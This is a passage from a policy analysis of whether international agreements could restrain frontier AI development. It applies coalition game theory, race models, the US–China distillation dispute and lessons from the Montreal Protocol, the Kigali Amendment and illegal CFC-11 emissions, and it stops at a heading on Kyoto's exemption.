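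The pessimistic view that voluntary treaties stay small or achieve little has held up fairly well. *The efficacy of international environmental agreements when adaptation matters* (Finus, Furini and Rohrer, 2021) models countries that can both cut emissions and protect themselves from damage, for example by building sea walls. Large coalitions were possible in some cases, but their potential gains were small. The one exception was when protection made prevention more valuable, but Finus et al. see no evidence for that assumption.

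All these models treat countries as identical, and dropping that assumption can make the predicted outcome better or worse. Grabisch and colleagues cite work by Yuliya Pavlova and Aart de Zeeuw in which large stable coalitions appear only if they include countries that value their emissions highly and suffer little from pollution. Those countries contribute little, so the treaty gains members without cutting emissions much. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal on frontier AI has a similar weakness.

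*The anti-paradox of cooperation* (Finus and McGinty, 2019) is more hopeful. It finds that a coalition of all countries can be stable, with very large gains, if the countries that benefit most from restraint also give up the least by exercising it. Those countries provide most of the restraint because it is worth it to them, and the others have little reason to leave because the treaty requires little of them. Payments between members make such a coalition easier to achieve. For AI, the states with frontier developers would have to provide most of the restraint, but they would give up a lot by doing so, and the American government does not accept that it would benefit. Unless that view changes, the favourable pattern seems unlikely.

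### A known threshold and an unknown one

In the cases discussed so far, each unit of restraint brings the same benefit. The incentives change if crossing a threshold leads to disaster, because a country whose own effort decides whether the world crosses it has a strong reason to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played a game in groups of ten.

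Each student had €11 to buy poker chips for a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each student in the group, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, each student lost a further sum. A separate €20, which the students could not spend on chips, ensured that nobody lost money overall.

Ten groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. Another ten knew the threshold, but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. Ten more knew the loss was €15, but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. The last ten faced both uncertainties. Before buying chips, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding. After the purchases, a computerised spinning wheel determined any uncertain values.

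| What the players knew | Groups that avoided disaster | Average chips pledged per group | Average chips bought per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 8 of 10 | 147 | 151 |
| Threshold only | 10 of 10 | 144 | 156 |
| Loss only | 0 of 10 | 158 | 77 |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 155 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, but uncertainty about the threshold did. Of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding disaster, and the other four had at least an 80 percent chance of failure. These 20 groups pledged slightly more than the groups that knew the threshold, but bought only about half of what they had pledged. Two groups that knew the threshold failed, each because one player contributed far less than promised.

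The payoffs explain the difference. If the threshold is 150 and nine players buy 15 chips each, the tenth can avoid a €15 loss by spending €6 on the last 15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip in that range reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and every chip also pays each player €0.05. A player who spends €1 therefore gets back €0.20, while the group as a whole gets €2. Each player wants the others to buy more, which is the original free-rider problem.

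Barrett and Dannenberg did not tell the students that the game was about climate change, and they argue that the results apply to other dangerous thresholds, such as those for space debris and antibiotic resistance. AI may be an even harder case because nobody knows which system would be dangerous. The compute thresholds that researchers and campaigners have proposed range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a factor of 10,000, whereas the highest possible threshold in the experiment was twice the lowest.

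A compute threshold set by treaty would not have the same effect. The students cooperated because missing the target would itself cost them €15. A country that trained a model slightly above a legal limit would have no particular reason to expect disaster from it. Better tests for dangerous capabilities could reduce the uncertainty, but they might have to reduce it a great deal. With the experiment's payoffs, the range of possible thresholds would have to shrink from 100 chips to about 16 before the last €1 chip paid for itself.

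The students in the experiment played once, for small sums, as equals, whereas governments negotiate for years and have more ways to put pressure on one another. But the experiment made cooperation easier in one respect, because avoiding disaster cost each player much less than the disaster would. A state that expects enormous gains from frontier AI might refuse to stop at a dangerous threshold even if everyone knew where it was. The paper suggests relying on other incentives, such as trade restrictions on countries that stay out of the agreement.

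### Tipping points, exit costs and supporters

Fear of a catastrophe may not hold a coalition together. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2026) models regions that can join or leave a climate coalition as the planet warms. Above a certain temperature, further warming raises the chance of a tipping point, an abrupt change that increases the damage. This threat makes regions more cautious, but it also makes it more tempting to let others cut emissions. In the simulations, the second effect is stronger, so the coalition shrinks and total emissions rise.

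Advanced regions form the core of that coalition, while emerging and developing regions join and leave. If AI followed the same pattern, late movers would be the least dependable members. But the simulation relies on estimates of climate damage, so it would be risky to apply its regional pattern to AI, where the most advanced country is currently the one refusing to join.

Grabisch and colleagues study a coalition that forms one step at a time, with a country joining or leaving at each step until none wants to move. They find that making countries pay to leave can produce a larger stable coalition. In the linear example with 100 countries, a benefit of 1 and a cost of 4.5, a country that leaves any coalition of more than five gains 3.5, because it saves 4.5 and loses 1. An exit charge above 3.5 would therefore keep every member in, even in a coalition of all 100. The charge would not persuade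 outsiders to join, and might deter them. Someone would also have to collect it from a state that had already left.

A country might also help without becoming a full member. Grabisch and colleagues describe a model by Erik Ansink and co-authors in which countries can be members, free riders or "supporters". Supporters back the agreement but do not coordinate their cuts with the members. Under fairly mild conditions, some countries in the model choose to be supporters. In an AI agreement, states with no frontier developer could be supporters by refusing to host forbidden training runs or by helping to pay for inspections.

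### Why real treaties have more members

The most obvious objection to these models is that real treaties are much bigger than they predict. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* reports that the average international environmental agreement has 25 members, and that more than three-quarters of these agreements have more than five. Economists call this mismatch the "paradox of international agreements".

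One explanation for large treaties is that many of them require little of their members. About 150 countries signed the climate and biodiversity conventions at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, and a chapter published by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, raised the possibility that such agreements merely committed states to what they would have done anyway. Harstad contrasts Kyoto's binding targets for a few dozen countries with the Paris Agreement of 2015, which has 195 signatories but lets each country set its own target.

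A modest treaty can do more than an ambitious one that few countries join, and still fall far short of what the danger requires. In the model with rising costs, suppose the members agree to give one another's benefits only a tenth of their full weight when deciding how much restraint to exercise. The stable coalition then grows from three countries to 21. Each member still does three times as much as it would alone, so the larger treaty adds 42 units of restraint instead of six. If the members reduce the weight to about a fiftieth, all 100 countries stay in. Total restraint then rises from 100 units to 300, but that total is only 3 percent of what full cooperation would achieve.

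Other replies concern how the models treat withdrawal. The basic version assumes that when one country leaves, the rest stay. Larger coalitions can be stable if countries expect one departure to lead to others. A coalition of four is unstable because one member can leave and the other three will remain. If a country leaves a coalition of five, however, another will follow, leaving only three, and that loss is large enough to keep all five in. Harstad gives the next stable sizes as eight, 13 and 20. This reasoning assumes that governments predict several moves ahead and believe that departures are permanent.

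Harstad also argues that the length of an agreement can discourage free-riding. When all the expected members take part, they prefer a long agreement. If one stays out, the others may sign only a short agreement, hoping that the absent country will join the next one. But countries invest less in clean technology just before a new negotiation, because a country that has already invested will be asked to cut more. The absent country also suffers from the resulting emissions, so it has more reason to join at the start. The mechanism works best when investment is neither very cheap nor very expensive relative to cutting energy use. It is not obvious what the equivalent of clean technology would be in an agreement on AI.

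The number of members cannot show which reply is right, since a treaty may be large because it requires little or because its members look ahead. Harstad also notes that there have been only two global climate agreements to compare with the theory, Kyoto and Paris.

Most of the models also allow only one treaty at a time. Geir Asheim and co-authors found in 2006 that two agreements side by side could leave every country better off than a single global one. Governments could try this with AI, for instance through one pact among states that host frontier developers and another among states that supply chips or could host data centres. Each pact would need fewer members to hold together, although a state outside both could still host AI training that both prohibit.

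## How does a race change the problem?

Economists built most models of treaty membership with pollution in mind. If a country that produces 2 percent of the world's emissions stays out of a climate treaty, the parties can still deal with the other 98 percent. But a state outside an AI agreement could do damage out of proportion to its size. The developers in any capable outsider might accidentally cause a catastrophe on their own. They might also overtake the developers that had stopped and give their government power over the parties, and that prospect gives a government a reason to stay out.

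### The least careful developer

With a weakest-link public good, the smallest contribution sets the level that everyone gets. The usual illustration is a low-lying island where each resident maintains a stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so nobody gains by building higher than that. Safety from AI is similar if one careless developer could release a system that nobody can control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) includes "incautious" actors as well as malicious ones among those who could cause catastrophic harm.

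The incentives differ from those of ordinary free-riding. Suppose each of ten states loses 3 units by holding back, and each gains 10 if all ten hold back but nothing if even one refuses. When the other nine hold back, the tenth gets 7 by joining them and 0 by refusing, so it has no reason to free-ride. But if it expects any of the others to refuse, it will refuse too, because it would otherwise lose 3 for nothing. The agreement could therefore last if the states trust one another, but it could collapse if even one government thinks the danger is imaginary.

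AI is probably not a pure case, because ten careless developers are more dangerous than one. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall chance is about 40 percent. If nine of them reduce their own risk to 0.1 percent, the overall chance falls to about 6 percent. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the tenth developer, and further care by the nine could remove less than one percentage point.

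A developer also needs enough computing power to matter. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges that malicious actors could probably still get small amounts of unregistered compute under its proposed system. It expects that the system could still govern the most powerful models, but that most policy goals would require some assurance that all relevant actors were complying. Better algorithms will probably increase the number of relevant actors.

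### When a state prefers to race

The same paper models the race itself. It proposes AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove to other countries what the chip had done, or stop it from breaking agreed rules. To see whether an agreement based on such chips would last, the paper considers two powers that can each keep the agreement or secretly defect. Once one detects the other's defection, both race without restrictions. The model has four quantities:

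- U(C) is the value to a state of cooperation by both sides, which the model sets at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, on the same scale.
- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both sides.
- P(W | D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it defects first.

Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0, so the first state to defect has an expected payoff of U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D). The agreement is stable if this payoff is less than 1 for each side.

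The paper's example assumes that U(W) is at most 1.5 and P(doom) is at least 10 percent. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount might put U(W) between 2 and 10, while one content with its present position would put it near 1. The estimate of P(doom) is based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. That answer allowed for possible coordination between governments, so the paper assumes a higher risk without it.

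With these values, the agreement is stable as long as P(W | D) is below 0.74. Defecting would make sense only if a state thought its odds of winning were at least about three to one. The result depends heavily on guesses about what governments want. For example, if U(W) is 2, the limit falls to 0.56.

A high enough risk makes cooperation better even for a state that is certain to win. This happens when P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W), or one-third if U(W) is 1.5. (The paper prints the threshold as 1/U(W), which does not follow from its own inequality.)

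Slow detection raises P(W | D) because it gives a state that breaks the agreement a longer head start. Chips that only report what they do could reveal a breach quickly and keep the contest nearly even. But both sides would still own a large stock of unrestricted computing power, which they could use for forbidden training as soon as the agreement failed. Chips that block forbidden training would make most breaches impossible, but a state that got around the block would gain more because its rival's chips would still be restricted.

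A state deciding whether to join faces a similar calculation, except that the leader begins with a better chance of winning. In a simplified case, cooperation is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, losing or catastrophe is worth 0, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 outside the treaty, so it stays out. A laggard with a 20 percent chance expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, so it joins. The paper suggests that such a leader might still join, but that would require a higher risk of catastrophe or a less valuable victory than its example assumes.

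| | Leader outside | Laggard outside | Leader inside | Laggard inside | Who joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.08 | 0.27 | 1 | 1 | Laggard only |
| Chance of catastrophe is 20% | 0.96 | 0.24 | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Laggard makes a concession worth 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.27 | 1.1 | 0.9 | Both |
| Winning is worth 2 | 1.44 | 0.36 | 1 | 1 | Laggard only |
| Each side thinks it has an 80% chance | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1 | 1 | Neither |

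The leader joins once its own estimate of the chance of catastrophe exceeds one in six, whatever researchers believe. A government that considers the risk a hoax, as President Trump has called it, would put P(doom) at zero and expect a payoff of 1.2 from racing.

A concession from the laggard can also change the leader's choice. In the starting case, any concession above 0.08 is enough, and the laggard could give up to 0.73 before it preferred to race. In environmental treaties, rich countries that industrialised early usually pay the late movers. An AI laggard might instead have to accept a lower training limit than the leader's. Many governments would see this as the gatekeeping that Pakistan's foreign minister warned about. The leader would worry that the laggard might withdraw the concession after catching up.

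Some disagreements are too large for a concession to settle. If each side thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, each wants at least 1.08 to join, but the treaty is worth only 2 in total. A concession also fails if winning is worth more than about 2.2, even when both sides agree on the odds. These figures assume that whatever one side gives up is worth the same to the other, which may be optimistic.

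The model probably understates the temptation to race. In the model, defeat by a rival is no better than extinction, but most governments would presumably prefer defeat. If losing were worth 0.3, the laggard would expect about 0.49 outside the treaty instead of 0.27. The model also leaves out the possibility that a state far ahead could use part of its lead to race more carefully, which the paper acknowledges would make defection more attractive.

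### Why fear may not stop a race

A higher estimate of the risk persuades a state to hold back only if it expects its rival to hold back too. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) describes a 2025 model by Tan that shows why. Two developers compete to deploy a system worth V, and the first to deploy pays a cost I. The system is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the leader gets a share 1 − S of V and the follower gets a share S. If it is not, both lose D.

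The leader's expected payoff is (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is SπV − (1 − π)D. Both include the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so it doesn't affect whether a developer prefers to lead or follow. Leading is better whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But the leader expects to gain only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). The range between these two values is the model's "Suicide Region", in which developers race even though they expect to lose by it.

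For example, suppose a system is worth 4 and costs 1 to deploy. If it is safe, the follower gets a tenth of the value and the leader gets the rest. The system is 90 percent likely to be safe, and a catastrophe would cost each developer 50. The leader's expected payoff is −2.76 and the follower's is −4.64. Each would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if neither deployed the system.

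Splitting the gains equally would remove the reward for being first, which is one argument for sharing technology to deter a race. But Kapelko notes that remedies such as an equal split or making developers liable for damage usually need an outside authority to enforce them. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary broker that would arrange cooperation between developers and spend its fees on safety research, but finds that this could backfire if the research also made AI more capable.

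### How laggards catch up

A leader's chance of winning depends partly on how easily others can follow it. Published research lets a trailing developer use a method without repeating the failed experiments that led to it. That developer can also buy chips that are legal to export, or try to get banned ones from smugglers. Controlling the chip supply limits access to chips but not to research that is already public.

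Open-weight models give laggards a finished product, because their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run and modify the model. Nobody can recall the copies, so UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the release of dangerous open-weight models as an irreversible risk. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

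In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that it tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a general text ranking. But the British and American governments also tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the most recent frontier models. A laggard can thus be close behind in everyday use but further behind in an ability that matters more for security.

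Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated these with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The team needed the expensive American model to answer each question only once and could then reuse the result.

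A compute threshold would easily miss training of this kind. One pass through the data with Qwen2.5-72B would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, assuming a generous 5,000 tokens per example. That is roughly a fortieth of the lowest threshold among the treaty proposals. Training the original Qwen model took far more, so distillation saves compute only for a developer that already has a good model.

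### The dispute over distillation

The American government regards much of this activity as theft. In an April 2026 memo, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China and other foreign actors of coordinated campaigns to extract capabilities from American models. According to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*, he alleged that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, and "jailbreaking" (tricks that defeat a model's safeguards) to expose proprietary information. In September several US agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale".

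China's commerce ministry called the September accusation groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports the ministry's view that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and that Washington wants a monopoly over computing power. In July, the ministry had said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). An article from Fudan University in Shanghai likewise presents the campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's progress.

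Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to a US official cited by AsiaOne, the Chinese side was open to acting against such theft but made no concrete commitments. The documents leave little doubt that Chinese developers distil American models, but published papers are not enough to establish whether companies also did so through thousands of disguised accounts.

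The same US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one of several factors, including better engineering, algorithms and data. All three spoke anonymously, and none of their claims is backed by a measurement.

### How far behind is China?

Estimates of China's lag depend on what the tests measure. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. On cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, performed like closed frontier models released four to seven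 months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months.

By the autumn, reports differed on whether China was catching up with the US in AI. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put China's lag at up to nine months and listed American export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers.

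A ranking from early December also shows a wide gap. The AI entrepreneur Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), reports that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth on the Artificial Analysis index, with a score of 47 against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the previous version of the index. Part of the drop came from a change in late October, when Artificial Analysis added harder software and science tasks and more unpublished questions. Qi thinks the new tests are fairer because they may expose weaknesses that the old ones missed.

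A lag of seven to nine months seems a reasonable estimate for late 2026, but it may grow. Qi suggests that American companies are beginning to pull away by using AI to improve AI, and are making their models harder to copy. If so, the leader would be more likely to win the race, and other countries would have to offer it more to join a treaty.

### Could the leader pause first?

Opponents of a pause argue that if the leading developers stopped, those behind them would soon pass them. The world would then have the same dangerous systems, perhaps from less careful developers, and the leading country would lose its influence over them. On this view, the leader is safest if it stays ahead. Barnett and Scher describe an extreme version, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. They consider the plan unacceptably dangerous because it could lead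 to war or to AI that nobody can control.

A common reply is that laggards rely on the leaders' chips and discoveries, so they would slow down too if the leaders did. The Shanghai researchers who trained a model on o1's answers cautioned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by the companies they copy. Distillation can save developers much of the work of matching another company's model, but it is little help in going further once that model stops improving.

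How long a pause could safely last depends on the strength of this effect. Suppose a laggard is eight months behind. It would catch up in eight months at the leader's former pace, in 16 at half that pace, and in 32 at a quarter. Nobody knows which figure is closest, because the leaders have never stopped.

The risk of the United States pausing alone depends partly on who is right in the distillation dispute. If Washington is right that copying explains most of China's progress, an American pause would slow China considerably and the fear of being overtaken is exaggerated. If China's progress comes mainly from its developers' own engineering, the pause would be riskier. Kimi K3 offers some support for the second possibility, since DW reported that it matched or beat a leading American model in some tests with far less computing power.

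A laggard may depend on the leader's chips for longer than on its ideas, because factories are harder to copy than methods. On 16 November the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. Such restrictions could give a leader more time to pause, but they also give the laggard a stronger reason to develop its own supply.

Barnett and Scher want governments first to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI development, and then to halt together if they decide to, so that no country is asked to stop alone. They leave open how international a halt would have to be, and how soon. They also describe a world in which countries slow AI by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. That would require less cooperation than a treaty, but it could escalate into war, and it would work only while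 governments could see what their rivals were building.

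## Do different obligations for late movers work?

Even if the leading countries agreed to halt dangerous AI development together, they would still have to decide which limits countries further behind should accept. Environmental agreements have usually given late movers different obligations. An agreement can give them later deadlines, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer does for developing countries, or lower targets. The Kyoto Protocol required the European Union to cut its emissions by 8 percent, but Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and Australia could raise its emissions by 8 percent. Kyoto also exempted developing countries from emissions targets, while the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own.

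Among the different obligations tried for late movers, later deadlines have the best record. Developing countries accepted a firm end date for ozone-destroying chemicals and mostly kept to it. The Kyoto Protocol instead exempted developing countries from emissions limits, which gave the United States a reason to refuse to ratify it and left the fastest-growing emissions without a limit. But a delay of several years is hard to apply to AI, where the second-place country is less than a year behind.

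### Past harm or present capacity?

Lawyers call the idea behind these arrangements "common but differentiated responsibilities". It means all states share a duty to deal with a problem but do not owe the same contribution. The 1992 UN climate convention made this a formal principle and added that developed countries should take the lead.

Governments disagree about why some countries should do more. Some argue that countries should pay for the damage they have already caused, and others that those with the most money and technology should do the most. The convention supports both views, since it refers to "respective capabilities" as well as responsibilities. The choice matters a great deal for a country that has recently become rich, because its past emissions are low but its capacity is high, and makes little difference for one like Britain, which industrialised early and is still rich.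 Todd Stern, then the US climate envoy, argued in 2012 that the world could no longer have two fixed categories of country, and that each should act according to its circumstances and abilities. Developing countries have replied that they need their emissions to survive, while many emissions in rich countries are a luxury.

Past harm is a weak basis for dividing obligations on AI. The leading developers have not caused the catastrophe that a treaty would aim to prevent, and the danger comes mainly from systems that nobody has built yet. A late mover could complain that the leaders started the race and have profited from it, but that complaint is about unfair advantage rather than past harm. Capacity to train frontier AI is a better basis, because the countries that have it are the ones that could create the danger.

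The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set different limits that favoured the leading naval powers, allowing Britain and the United States five tons of battleships each for every three allowed to Japan. Japan accepted the lower limit but gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. If an AI treaty locked in the current ranking, a country that was behind could respond similarly once it felt strong enough.

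### The Montreal Protocol's grace period

The Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy ozone, the best known being the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country can delay its obligations by ten years if it consumes less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year. These countries are called Article 5 parties.

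The ceiling of 0.3 kilograms also applies during the delay, so that an exempt country cannot expand without limit. Suppose a country of 100 million people consumes 10,000 tonnes a year, or 0.1 kilograms per person. It could increase its consumption to 30,000 tonnes but no further. The later cuts are measured from a baseline, which is either the country's average consumption in 1995–97 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever is lower. If the country averaged 20,000 tonnes in those years, its CFC limits would be as follows:

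| | Limit for the example country | Cut from its baseline |
|---|---|---|
| From July 1999 | 20,000 tonnes | None (freeze) |
| From 2005 | 10,000 tonnes | 50% |
| From 2007 | 3,000 tonnes | 85% |
| From 2010 | 0 | 100% |

A baseline set in future years gives a country a reason to put off early cuts, because consuming more in those years allows it to consume more afterwards. The ceiling reduces this incentive but does not remove it.

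Developed countries froze their CFC consumption in 1989, had to cut it by 75 percent by 1994, and had to stop by 1996. In 1990 the parties had planned to end CFC use in developed countries by 2000 and in developing countries by 2010. They then brought the developed countries' deadline forward to 1996 but kept the 2010 deadline, which widened the gap from ten years to 14. For HCFCs, the less harmful chemicals that replaced many CFCs, developed countries had to phase them out by 2020 and developing countries have until 2030, with a small allowance after that for servicing old equipment.

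The delay alone did not bring in all the important late movers. The 1987 version of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* already offered ten extra years, but only a general promise to help arrange subsidies, loans and other aid. China and India joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to create what became the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' costs of switching. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) credits the fund with helping to attract China.

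The present text acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply depends on finance and technology from other parties. If a developing country has done all it can and still cannot comply because that help was inadequate, it can notify the other parties. They must then discuss the case, and cannot start non-compliance proceedings against the country in the meantime. This protects late movers from having to meet obligations that others have made impossible, but it also gives them a possible excuse for not complying.

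Even so, developing countries accepted binding targets with deadlines. After the parties' meeting in November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat put the overall share of ozone-depleting substances phased out at 99.5 percent.

### The Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase these down as well. They divided developing countries into a main group, which includes China and Brazil, and a group of ten hot countries that got more time. The ten are India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. OzonAction's *The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* sets out the schedules:

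| | Most developed countries | Most developing countries | Ten hot countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline years | 2011–13 | 2020–22 | 2024–26 |
| First limit | 10% cut in 2019 | Freeze in 2024 | Freeze in 2028 |
| Next steps | 40% cut in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 10% cut in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 10% cut in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 |
| Final step | 85% cut in 2036 | 80% cut in 2045 | 85% cut in 2047 |

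Five former Soviet states, including Russia, also got slightly easier first targets than other developed countries. Each country's baseline includes a share of its past HCFC allowance, because HFCs would replace some HCFCs. The share is 65 percent for developing countries and 15 percent for most developed ones, so developing countries have more room to grow before the limits affect them.

The later schedule includes Qatar and Kuwait, which are among the richest countries in the world, so it does not simply follow income. The parties' stated reason was that some alternatives to HFCs work less well in very hot weather and manufacturers needed time to improve them. A separate exemption lets 34 hot countries, from Algeria to Turkmenistan, delay the limits on certain air conditioners by a further four years where no suitable alternative exists. A technical reason like this can be checked, and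 it should become weaker as the alternatives improve.

The schedule for the ten hot countries leaves most of the reduction until the end. They may use 70 percent of their baseline in 2046 but only 15 percent in 2047. A government that has to make such a large cut at once will be tempted to ask for more time, and the parties have not yet had to enforce any limit on this group.

Compliance has been good so far. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all parties have met their initial targets, and 175 of the 198 parties to the Montreal Protocol have ratified the amendment. In a July draft of that note, the Secretariat counted only one developed country that had missed its targets. Almost all developing countries in the main group had met the 2024 freeze.

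HFC consumption and production in developing countries peaked in 2022 and then fell, well before any of these countries had to make a cut. The fall may be evidence that late movers will act before a deadline if they know it is coming, but a few more years of data would be more convincing. The main group's last baseline year was also 2022, so some importers may have bought more that year to secure a higher limit and then used up their stocks.

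Extra time also did not make every late mover join quickly. Saudi Arabia and Pakistan did not join until 2025, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025*, and Iran, Iraq and Qatar have still not joined. Their group faces no limit before 2028, so they had little reason to hurry.

A long delay may not be in a late mover's interest. Andersen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HFC Phasedown Under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, argue that a faster schedule would save money for developing countries and the donors who help them. Late movers can sometimes skip a generation of technology, and a factory owner who moves directly to the newest refrigerant pays for one conversion instead of two. That advantage disappears if the grace period encourages owners to install equipment they will soon have to replace.

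### The illegal CFC-11 emissions

A grace period only postpones the question of whether a country will comply. The Montreal Protocol banned CFC production worldwide from 2010, but a few years later producers in eastern China were making CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam.

Scientists discovered this through two networks that measure CFC-11 in the air at 13 remote sites around the world. Because researchers know roughly how quickly the gas breaks down, they can calculate how much is still entering the atmosphere. Old foam and cooling equipment were bound to keep leaking some CFC-11 after 2010, but the concentration should have fallen faster each year. Instead, the decline had slowed by 2013. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) announced that emissions had risen.

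Stations in South Korea and Japan helped locate the source by recording higher concentrations of CFC-11 when polluted air arrived from China. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used wind data to trace the emissions mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, the region emitted about 7,000 tonnes more each year in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, which was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reports in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* that its 2018 investigation of Chinese foam manufacturers found widespread illegal use of CFC-11.

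The emissions then fell quickly, as later estimates from NOAA (2021) show:

| | World (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Peak years, from 2014 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Publicity and pressure from other parties probably helped reduce CFC-11 emissions, but may not have been the only cause. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, also measured chemicals that factories release when they make CFC-11. Emissions of these chemicals started to fall one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017–18. They write that timely reporting, followed by action from Chinese industry and government, may have prevented a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

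Because of the breach, foam in eastern China contained an estimated 75,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in 2019 than before 2013, and this will leak out slowly. Nobody has identified where the rest of the extra emissions came from, because the monitoring network has gaps. In November 2026 the parties discussed building more stations but could not agree on how to run them.

Developing countries had to freeze their use of HCFCs in 2013, just as illegal emissions of CFC-11 were rising. Foam manufacturers had used HCFCs as a substitute for CFC-11, so some may have returned to it when HCFCs became scarcer. The timing alone doesn't prove this, but it suggests that late movers may need help meeting more than one deadline.

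The case is more encouraging than damaging for the ozone treaty. A large late mover's industry broke the rules after its grace period ended, other countries found out, and the emissions stopped within about two years of the announcement. But the episode lasted about six years, which the ozone layer could withstand because damage to it builds up gradually. Six years of secret frontier AI development could leave a country far ahead of the countries that had kept the agreement.

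### Kyoto's exemption

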